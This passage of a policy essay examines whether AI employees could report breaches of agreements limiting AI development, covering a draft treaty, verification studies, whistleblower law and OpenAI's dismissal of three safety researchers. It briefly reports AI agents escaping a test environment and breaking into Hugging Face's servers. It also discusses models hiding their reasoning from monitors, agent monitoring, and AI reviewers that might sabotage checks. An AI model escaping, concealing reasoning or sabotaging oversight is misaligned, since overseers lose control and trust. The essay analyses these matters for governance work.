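Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue for a much stricter approach in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that leading developers already exceed. An International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would carry out the treaty and verify compliance. The drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law and offer the text only as an illustration.

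*Article X* of the draft would protect people who report violations in good faith. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with important information, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are in danger because of the report. People may report completed, attempted or planned violations, such as hidden chips, undeclared data centres, forbidden training and false declarations. They may also report anything else that poses a serious risk of human extinction.

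The table compares Article X with Clark and Sohn's plan for general disarmament, as Rotblat described it. A dash means his account mentions no such provision.

| | Clark and Sohn, 1960 | Article X |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Anyone with information must report it immediately | None |
| Who has protection | People and organisations | People, including relatives and close associates |
| Receiving body | UN Inspection Service | ISIA or any member government |
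| Reprisals | No nation may penalise informants, directly or indirectly | Members must prevent reprisals by anyone; mistreatment violates the treaty |
| Secrecy agreements | – | Void if they restrict a protected report |
| Anonymous reports | – | Allowed |
| Reward | Under rules made by the UN General Assembly | Mentions "incentives" but specifies none |
| Asylum | For informants and their families | Asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents and secure transit |

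Article X is better suited to people who work for private companies than Clark and Sohn's proposal, which forbade nations to penalise informants. An AI engineer is more likely to be penalised by an employer. Under Article X, members would have to stop companies from dismissing, demoting or blacklisting people who report. Other reprisals it forbids include cancelling a visa and restricting a person's movement. The provision on travel is meant to help people who, like Vanunu, cannot leave their country.

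Article X does not require employees to report, so an employee who says nothing does not violate it. The draft forbids criminal proceedings as a reprisal, but it does not make clear whether a government could still prosecute an engineer for having helped with the illegal training before reporting it.

Allowing reports to any member government is risky. If the United States and China had both joined the treaty, an American engineer could claim protection for telling the Chinese government about a secret American training run. The report might be true and useful, but officials in Washington would probably call it espionage. Clark and Sohn avoided this problem by naming a single international body to receive reports.

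The article also links reports to inspections. If the ISIA receives credible information, its 15-member Executive Council can order a challenge inspection based on the agency's own analysis. No government has to make the accusation, so an insider's report could lead to an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a state can request one. But the article's voting rule is weaker. An inspection needs a majority, so eight members could block it by withholding their votes, while the convention's rule would require 12 of 15 members to vote against it.

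The accused state would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left, which might stop somebody from removing chips but would not stop an engineer from deleting files. An insider could therefore help inspectors even after they arrived, by telling them which records had existed and where copies might be.

### How verification studies rate reporting by staff

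Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements mostly focus on hardware, but they see staff reporting as one of the few methods that could start soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible in less than a year.

The most detailed comparison is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews and had not yet been peer reviewed. It considers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and describes six methods, each of which might be able to verify compliance on its own if states developed it fully.

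| Method | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they run | Most detailed view of the work | Unsolved technical problems; states may not trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips | Engineers could add them to existing chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
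| Sensors | Inspectors compare power use with declared work and repeat parts of it | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems and limited precision |
| Reporting by staff | Employees tell inspectors about violations | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors question employees | Simple, with many precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
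| National intelligence | States spy on one another | May work without cooperation | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues place satellite images, cameras and inspections of suspected sites in a lower group of 15 methods, which they consider too limited or too easy to evade on their own. Reporting by staff therefore ranks above satellites but has no clear place among the six. Its main advantage is that it needs no new equipment. If the chips already in use turned out to be insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

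The paper also explains how a reporting programme could work under close surveillance. A company would regularly send its relevant staff to a building controlled by the inspectors, and everyone would stay for the same length of time. Secret police watching the door would then learn nothing from seeing an engineer go in, a protection that Rotblat's monitoring offices in Iraq lacked. Each employee would use a supervised computer to read the company's declarations about their own work. A company representative and an inspector would be in the room, but neither could see the screen.

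Reading the declarations would help staff who know only part of a project notice violations. An engineer may not know that her company is breaking an agreement, but may know that her team used 5,000 chips in March, when the company declared only 2,000. Managers who divide up the work to keep staff ignorant would therefore also have to make every false declaration match what each employee knew.

A company could still send only loyal staff, or impostors. Inspectors might detect this by checking publication records and asking questions that a real specialist could answer. The largest suppliers have around 100,000 employees each, so inspectors could meet only the most relevant staff. The number of people who knew about a violation would depend on what it was. Builders, suppliers and accountants might notice a secret data centre, while perhaps only a few researchers and managers would know about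 a false test result.

Published contributor lists give a rough idea of how many people work on a large AI model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Under the formula used earlier for secret projects, a 90 per cent chance of a report within a year would require each GPT-4 contributor to have about a 0.8 per cent chance of reporting, and each Gemini contributor about 0.18 per cent. These figures are optimistic, because many contributors would not notice a violation.

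Reporting can also protect the other verification methods. A state that wanted to defeat a chip's security features would need people to find a flaw or tamper with the hardware, and any of them could report it. One academic told the researchers that the United States had only 100 to 200 specialists in hardware security, including graduate students. Inspectors might be able to give most of them a chance to report.

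*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives hardware a more central role. It concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. Its plan relies on special verification equipment and a data centre that both sides have checked. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), the paper's appendix on personnel says that reporting programmes could be reliable if key people could speak from secure, neutral places. The appendix reportedly adds that the programmes would be of limited use in areas such as national security, because a state could hide the violation from staff, frighten them or choose loyal ones. The initiative supports AI whistleblowers, so it had no obvious reason to overstate these limits.

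The two studies disagree less than their different emphases suggest. Miles Brundage contributed to both, and Baker and colleagues also say it is unclear how effective reporting would be. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, including treaties that cover secret military uses of AI. A military project can select staff for loyalty, as the Soviet programme did, while a commercial developer has to hire from a small pool of specialists who often move between rivals. Reporting is therefore most promising for commercial work in the years before the hardware is ready.

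### What a pledge to report would need to specify

Suppose several developers agree that none of them will let a new model do AI research inside the company until an outside evaluator has approved it. The agreement also sets up an independent office to receive reports. Staff could then sign a pledge like this:

> If I learn firsthand that my employer has let a new model do AI research before the evaluator approved it, I will tell the agreement's reporting office within 14 days. I will give the model's internal name, the dates and the location of any records I know of. I will not hand over model weights, code or training data. This promise binds me once 100 employees of my company have signed it. I may report sooner.

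**The agreement and the trigger.** The pledge names one agreement and one forbidden act, so a signer does not have to decide whether the company is being "irresponsible". In the tax experiment by Zickfeld and colleagues, the oath that worked best also described the exact act. But a company could call its new model an update to an old one, so the agreement would have to define "new". A numerical limit like the one in the draft treaty is easier to define, but an engineer who works on one part of a training run may not know the total.

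The phrase "at first hand" excludes office rumours, because a rumour reported by several people could look like several independent reports. Signers only have to give inspectors something to check, as Janabi did when he described a route that turned out to be blocked by a wall. They do not have to prove the breach or copy documents.

The office that receives reports must be outside the company and have the right to inspect its records. A company hotline would not be enough, because the managers who run it may have approved the breach. The agreement should also name a second body, such as a national regulator, in case the office ignores a report.

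The two-week limit gives a signer time to find out whether the evaluator's approval has simply arrived late. A shorter limit might produce more mistaken reports, while a longer one would make it easier to keep waiting for better evidence as the model went on working.

**Trade secrets.** Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors and companies agree in advance what staff may disclose. Staff might be allowed to describe the violation in general terms and give enough information to investigate it, but not to transfer models, data or code. The pledge follows the same rule. It cannot cancel a secrecy contract, so the developers would have to waive theirs for such reports when they made the agreement.

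### How a threshold changes the risk

"Pacing the Frontier" gives a rough idea of how many people might sign. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, of the share of each company's employees who had signed by the evening of the launch. The table applies those shares to the hypothetical 200-person secret project.

| Company | Share who signed | Signers among 200 staff | Chance of a report if each signer has a 2% chance of reporting | Chance each signer would need for a 90% chance of a report |
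|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | About 20 | 33% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | About 7 | 13% | 29% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | About 4 | 8% | 45% |

Senior researchers seem to have signed more often than other staff, so an important project might include more signers than this. But probably far fewer people would promise to report their employer than signed a petition their employer supported.

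A threshold protects people who walk out better than people who report. Suppose a company is willing to dismiss at most 20 researchers. If 20 people walk out, they could all lose their jobs, but if 200 do, only one in ten will. The company may pick out the organisers, but most of the others will be safer for having acted together. A person who reports usually acts alone, and the company can dismiss one employee however many people have signed.

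Keeping the list of signers secret protects someone who reports more than a high threshold does. Suppose 200 of a company's 5,000 employees know about a breach. If 100 employees have signed, about four of those 200 will be signers, and if the list is public, managers who learn of a report will suspect those four first. If 1,000 have signed, managers will have about 40 suspects. If the list is secret, they will have 200 suspects however many have signed. The forum proposal would publish the names once enough people had signed. That makes sense for a walkout, because everyone would see who had left, but it would expose people who had pledged to report to suspicion.

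A threshold can make signing a pledge to report less frightening. Until 100 people have signed, nobody has promised anything, and after that each signer knows that at least 99 colleagues have made the same promise. The disadvantage is that signers may wait for one another to report. Each should report anyway, because a second independent report would make the first more credible.

The threshold should apply to each company separately, because a report about one company is useful even if nobody elsewhere has signed. A walkout at one company, by contrast, might only help its rivals. Some staff may still think it unfair to expose their own employer while rivals can cheat unnoticed. The organisers could reassure them by publishing the number of signers at each named company, which the forum proposal would not do.

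Somebody would also have to hold the secret list. An employer that obtained it before the hundredth signature would know which staff were willing to report, even though none of them had yet promised to.

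## Could AI staff report a broken agreement today?

AI staff can report a broken agreement only if their company has made one. By the end of November 2026, some leading AI developers had publicly promised to let outsiders examine their work, but the promises were voluntary and some were loosely worded. No binding international limit on AI development appears to exist, and no international body could receive a report of a breach.

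### What a company could break

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch, 2026) says the accord contains four commitments and President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one of the commitments as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge worded that way is hard to break, because a company could let an evaluator see very little and still claim to have a partner.

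Earlier in September, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators with roughly the access its own employees have, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In October Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the models' internal design). Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question, but it cannot veto METR's findings.

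OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says they meet its commitments under the accord, which may also be true, since the accord seems to require less than the pledge. Outsiders could notice this gap without a whistleblower because the main terms are public. Reports from staff would matter more if a manager deleted records before the evaluators saw them.

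### Where a report could go

An employee who knew of a breach could approach several bodies, but none has both the responsibility and the power to enforce these promises.

| Receiving body | What it could act on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Does not enforce voluntary promises |
| California's attorney general | Breaches of the state's frontier AI law | Can act on a promise only if breaking it also breaks the law |
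| US Congress | Anything a committee chooses to investigate | Members may use a report for political ends |
| METR, inside Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Cannot order the company to change anything |
| Apollo Research, inside OpenAI | Signs that models undermine their developers' control | Restrictions on publishing what staff say |
| AI Whistleblower Initiative | Requests for support from insiders | Cannot inspect a company |

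Congress may soon take more interest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and signalled that they would examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Committees can demand documents and testimony, but they first need to know what to ask for. Koch and colleagues cite a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents. An employee could tell a committee which records to request.

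Evaluators inside a company are better placed to check a report quickly, and their work already involves talking to staff. But companies choose their evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators may publish, and some have much weaker terms than METR. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

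Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Under its agreement with OpenAI, whose terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may not publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

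The rule has some merit, because an evaluator that must check what it hears is less likely to publish a false story like Curveball's. Apollo could still use an employee's tip to decide where to look. But an evaluator that asks OpenAI to confirm a statement reveals that somebody made it, and if only a few people knew the fact, managers might guess who had talked. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. These would help only if evaluators could also use what they learned without exposing their source.

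### What the law protects

Ordinary American whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, as the Right to Warn signers complained, so they may not protect someone who reports a broken voluntary promise. Retaliation is also hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

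California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when they report a breach of that law or a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer outside a safety team would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

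The California law could still give some voluntary promises legal force. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover their use of outside assessors. If a company broke a promise about evaluators that it had included in its framework, an employee could report a violation of state law. A promise that a chief executive makes only on social media does not have this effect. The law also does not list outside evaluators among the people staff can safely report to, so telling the attorney general may be safer than telling METR, even if METR's staff work in the same building.

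In the EU, people can report breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office anonymously, and EU law protects workers who report such breaches. That protection would probably do little for someone fired by an American company in San Francisco.

A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people than California's. It was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters must introduce it again.

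The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be one of the following:

- a security weakness that could let others, including foreign entities, steal or acquire AI technology;
- a violation of federal law on developing or using AI;
- a company's failure to respond adequately to a specific danger that AI may pose to the public.

The list does not include broken agreements. An employee who reported that a company had shut out its evaluators would have to argue that the company was also ignoring a specific danger.

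### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate, and made the OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak its main technical contact. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. None of the three is known to have reported a broken agreement, but the case tests how freely AI staff can talk to outside evaluators.

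The dispute began with the design of OpenAI's models. Many AI models write out some of their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it to catch misbehaviour. Balesni wanted developers to agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

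On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

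OpenAI's research leaders said the three safety researchers the company had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). In the same statement, they said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

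The three researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and that it did not identify any message. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In their letter, summarised in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

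Wang's case seems to have little to do with outsiders. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

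OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and it says it generally keeps employment matters private. But The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details, so outsiders can't check the accusation. Koch and his co-authors stress that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed the accord, but this timing is weak evidence against the company because its security team had apparently examined the phones before the signing.

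Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It has not done so, and the November agreements provide for further work with METR. It is harder to check his claim that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, or Wang's worry that staff will be too frightened to tell auditors what is happening. Both have a grievance against OpenAI, but the worry is plausible, because if the company did not explain which messages or disclosures had broken its rules, the remaining staff cannot easily tell how to avoid being dismissed too.

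### What staff may tell whom

Clear written rules would have helped whichever side is right. If the researchers revealed secrets, the rules might have stopped them, or at least let OpenAI identify which one they broke. If they only did their jobs, the rules would have made it harder for OpenAI to treat authorised conversations as misconduct. OpenAI already had reason to expect this kind of trouble, because in April 2024 it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

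The rules would need to cover people and subjects as well as organisations. Greenblatt worked for Redwood, METR contracted him to help analyse logs from the Hugging Face incident, and METR later hired him. A message to him about those logs could have been part of the investigation, but one about Astra's design could have been a leak.

They also need to say how staff may communicate. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", and anyone reporting a breach would have an especially good reason to use them if the company might ask to see their phone. But investigators looking for a leak can see them as an attempt to hide evidence. Evaluators could run a separate reporting channel that the company agrees not to search, and staff could use company systems for routine work with the evaluators.

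Anthropic has set clearer rules for its work with METR. Hindustan Times reports that employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. But Balesni's proposed agreement would restrict model architectures. If Anthropic joined such an agreement and then secretly built a model that hid its reasoning, its staff could hardly explain the breach to METR without discussing the model's architecture. A narrow exception, similar to the sample pledge's rule on trade secrets, could let them report the breach without describing the architecture.

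## Where does the comparison with weapons scientists hold, and where does it fail?

Rotblat expected reporting to work well against nuclear weapons because hiding an arsenal takes many specialists, and because people fear nuclear war enough to overcome their loyalty to a government. An AI agreement would only partly meet these conditions, and how far it did would depend largely on what it limited. Large training runs need conspicuous buildings and hundreds of people, while research on algorithms may need only a few people and a few chips.

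| Condition | Weapons programmes | Large AI training runs | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of a breach | Clear for a hidden bomb, less so for germ research | Often a matter of degree | Depends on how the agreement defines forbidden research |
| Visibility from outside | Good for reactors, poor for laboratories | Good for data centres, poor for what runs in them | Very poor |
| People who must know | Thousands for a missile force, eight for one Iraqi toxin project | Hundreds at present | Perhaps a few |
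| Cost of reporting | Often prison or exile | Dismissal, lost shares or a lawsuit; possibly prison in a classified project | The same |
| Loyalties | Mainly the nation | Company, nation or a belief that one's own side must win | The same |

### How clear is a breach?

Any hidden warhead would break a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, but a training run breaks a limit only if it is large enough, and an engineer who worked on it may not know whether it was. Suppose an agreement bans runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, as the draft treaty on Soares and Yudkowsky's website would. An engineer knows that her team used 1,000 chips for 30 days and that each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at 35 per cent of full speed, the total was about 0.9 × 10²⁴, which is within the limit, but at 45 per cent it was about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is over it. To find out, she would need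 records of how efficiently the chips ran, which another team may hold.

Limits on operations or test scores may also fail to capture what governments want to prevent, as Baker and colleagues warn. An engineer who correctly judged a model dangerous could therefore be mistaken in thinking it broke the rules.

A limit on the pace of progress would be even harder to apply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,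 agreed that AI was speeding up research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had seen unreleased test results and interviewed researchers, yet it found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a single employee is unlikely to be more certain.

AI staff may also find it harder to share proof. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and METR found some of the redactions difficult to describe without revealing secrets. A weapons scientist can give inspectors the address of a plant without explaining how to make the weapon, but an AI researcher who reports forbidden research may have to explain the method to show that it is forbidden. The body receiving the report would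 therefore need people it could trust with the explanation.

AI differs less from biological weapons than from other weapons, because in biology a breach can depend on whether the work is defensive. A limit on operations is at least the same whatever a company intends.

### What can outsiders see?

Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, and Baker notes that obtaining them in a usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Inspectors can therefore focus more on the material than on the design. Counting AI chips is less conclusive, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips.

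Much of the work on algorithms uses too little computing power to be detected. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half had taken less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that size.

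Outsiders would have a better chance of detecting secret algorithm research in its later stages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them on more chips. Scher suggests that inspectors at large data centres review training code for unfamiliar methods, which could expose an algorithm developed elsewhere in secret. A government with a large secret data centre could evade this check too.

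UN inspectors exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme by tracing its purchases of growth medium, but developing a new algorithm requires no such purchase. Insiders should therefore matter more for enforcing limits on research than limits on data centres. However, research small enough to hide from satellites may also have very few insiders. By contrast, Baker and colleagues expect that hiding a large training run by spreading it across an extremely scattered network of small sites would require many accomplices.

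### How many people would know?

Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI, though counts range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. An authority could brief that many people on what the agreement forbids and where to report a breach. Melman's plan, by contrast, needed radio, television and newspapers because almost any industrial worker might have seen evidence of a violation.

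A ban would also change who does the work. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Few of the people who carried on would probably believe in the ban, so a secret project would have fewer witnesses, and they would be less willing to talk.

Automation could reduce the number of witnesses even without a ban. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the first results, in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person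 supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked entirely without people.

These figures measure who does the work, not how many people know about it, so they do not mean that a quarter of the human witnesses have gone. But a task can lose witnesses even if a human still supervises it. If one researcher directs AI agents that do what five colleagues used to do, five people who might have noticed a breach are no longer there. The remaining supervisor may also see less of the detail. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint, automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. The monitoring is meant to catch agents that behave dangerously, so it might not flag one that followed instructions to do forbidden research.

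Automation makes secrets easier to keep by reducing the number of people who know them and the time they have to keep quiet. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Even a much smaller change would matter. In the simple leak model, a 200-person project lasting two years has a 90 per cent chance of at least one report if each member has a nearly 0.6 per cent chance of reporting it each year. If AI cut the staff to 20, each would need a chance of nearly 6 per cent a year to produce the same result, or about 11 per cent if AI also halved the project's length.

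Even if AI takes over much of the research, some people who could report a breach will probably remain. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish's summary of METR's finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Baker and colleagues expect that even fully automated engineering would leave company leaders, data centre staff and people who oversee the AI. The leaders may have ordered the breach, and the data centre staff may not know what the chips are doing, so losing the researchers would be serious. But leaders sometimes report too, as Pasechnik and Chang Hsien-yi did when they were senior managers.

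Six months of one company's own figures are not enough to predict how far this will go. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other measures, including the share of research spending that goes on capital. If developers published that share, a steep rise would be a warning that machines were replacing potential witnesses. A count of the people with access to each project would be an even better measure.

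### Should AI systems report?

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI systems used for engineering to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. The number of potential reporters would then grow as companies automated their research, and AI systems have no job or visa to lose. A developer could remove the behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers agreements that models will not help break treaties, and proposes checking developers' compliance by repeating part of a model's training.

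One objection is that AI agents might make false reports. Anthropic's monitor analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. If agents wrongly reported a breach that often, those at one company would file over 21,000 false reports a month. A thousand matching reports would not be much stronger evidence than one, because copies of the same model may all make the same mistake. A manager could also mislead the agents, for example by telling them that an evaluator had approved the work.

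A more basic objection is that developers are trying to stop AI agents from acting outside their instructions. An agent that may contact outsiders whenever it suspects a breach could leak secrets by mistake or because somebody had tricked it. It would be safer to let agents refuse the work and leave a message in a log that inspectors can read. Inspectors could also use an AI system of their own. Scher describes AI reviewers that would read a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules. He warns that people might trick these systems too, or that the systems might sabotage the checks. Either way, a person would have to investigate before anyone acted on the result.

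### What would it cost to speak?

An employee of a commercial developer who reports a breach risks being dismissed, being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement and losing their shares. These penalties are much lighter than Vanunu's 18 years in prison, and the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were free to publish their side.

Critics can also resign in public. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, the heads of several companies called for slower development. But Coxon warned of a general danger, and an employee who revealed a specific secret would probably face more legal risk.

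Money may do more to keep AI staff quiet than it did to keep weapons scientists quiet. ETV Bharat wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Employees who expect to sell their shares soon after that have a good reason to delay reporting a violation, and a report that lowered the share price would also cost their colleagues money.

A reward can make up for lost money but not for years in prison. Scher recommends the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme as a model. It gives people who report violations 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An employee who stood to lose $5 million in shares would need a penalty of between $17 million and $50 million to break even, depending on the percentage awarded. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise may owe no penalty, in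 which case there would be no reward.

Governments could pay people who report on other governments, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that this may look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Payment would also make it easier for the accused state to call these citizens spies.

### Whose side are they on?

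Rotblat hoped that scientists would learn loyalty to mankind, but some AI staff may already have a more immediate reason to report violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that people involved in a secret violation may fear what they are building. More than 1,200 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", so such fears are fairly common, though signing a statement is much easier than reporting an employer.

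Loyalty to a company is probably weaker than loyalty to a nation, since a dismissed researcher may find work with a competitor and does not have to leave home. But some researchers chose their company because they thought it more careful than its rivals, and they may believe that exposing it would let a more reckless company win. This resembles what Soviet scientists heard about American cheating. Fear of losing to another country could also discourage researchers from reporting violations.

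McCandlish used a related argument to defend Anthropic's redactions. He wrote that publishing what was speeding up the company's research could show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger. That is a reasonable case for hiding technical details, but a manager could also use it to justify hiding that the company had broken an agreement. Staff would have less reason to accept that excuse if they knew that inspectors were checking rival companies too.

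### China and classified projects

Staff in China would have fewer safe ways to report than staff in California. China could charge a researcher with revealing state secrets for giving an international body information about a Chinese developer, even a private one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes both asylum and reporting channels that work under intense state surveillance. But asylum helps only people who can leave the country, and a government that fears defections can stop its researchers from leaving.

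Published research is a safer source of clues. The IAEA studies scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks an AI authority could do the same. If a group of Chinese or American researchers suddenly stopped publishing, inspectors could ask why, much as Rotblat wanted scientists to notice when a colleague went quiet. This would be weak evidence, because companies also keep research secret from competitors.

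A classified American project would have many of the same problems as a Chinese one. Officials could choose staff for their loyalty, divide up the work and prosecute anyone who talked. International inspectors might ask for interviews, but Scher suggests that a researcher's own government could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. An engineer is unlikely to accuse their government while one of its officials is listening. Lie detectors would not solve this problem. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests reliably identify liars. A security service could also use them to look for informants.

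Leaders who want to keep an agreement could order their own staff to report breaches. Scher cites a precedent from 1973, when James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such an order resembles the broadcast in Szilard's story, and it has the same weakness if the leaders themselves ordered the violation.

In secret government programs, defectors and recruited spies are more likely sources than staff who report to an inspectorate. Western governments learned about Biopreparat from Pasechnik only because he could travel. The Soviet Union could not run its institutes without people like him, but a future government may be able to give much of its secret research to AI.

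### Who spoke first in 2026?

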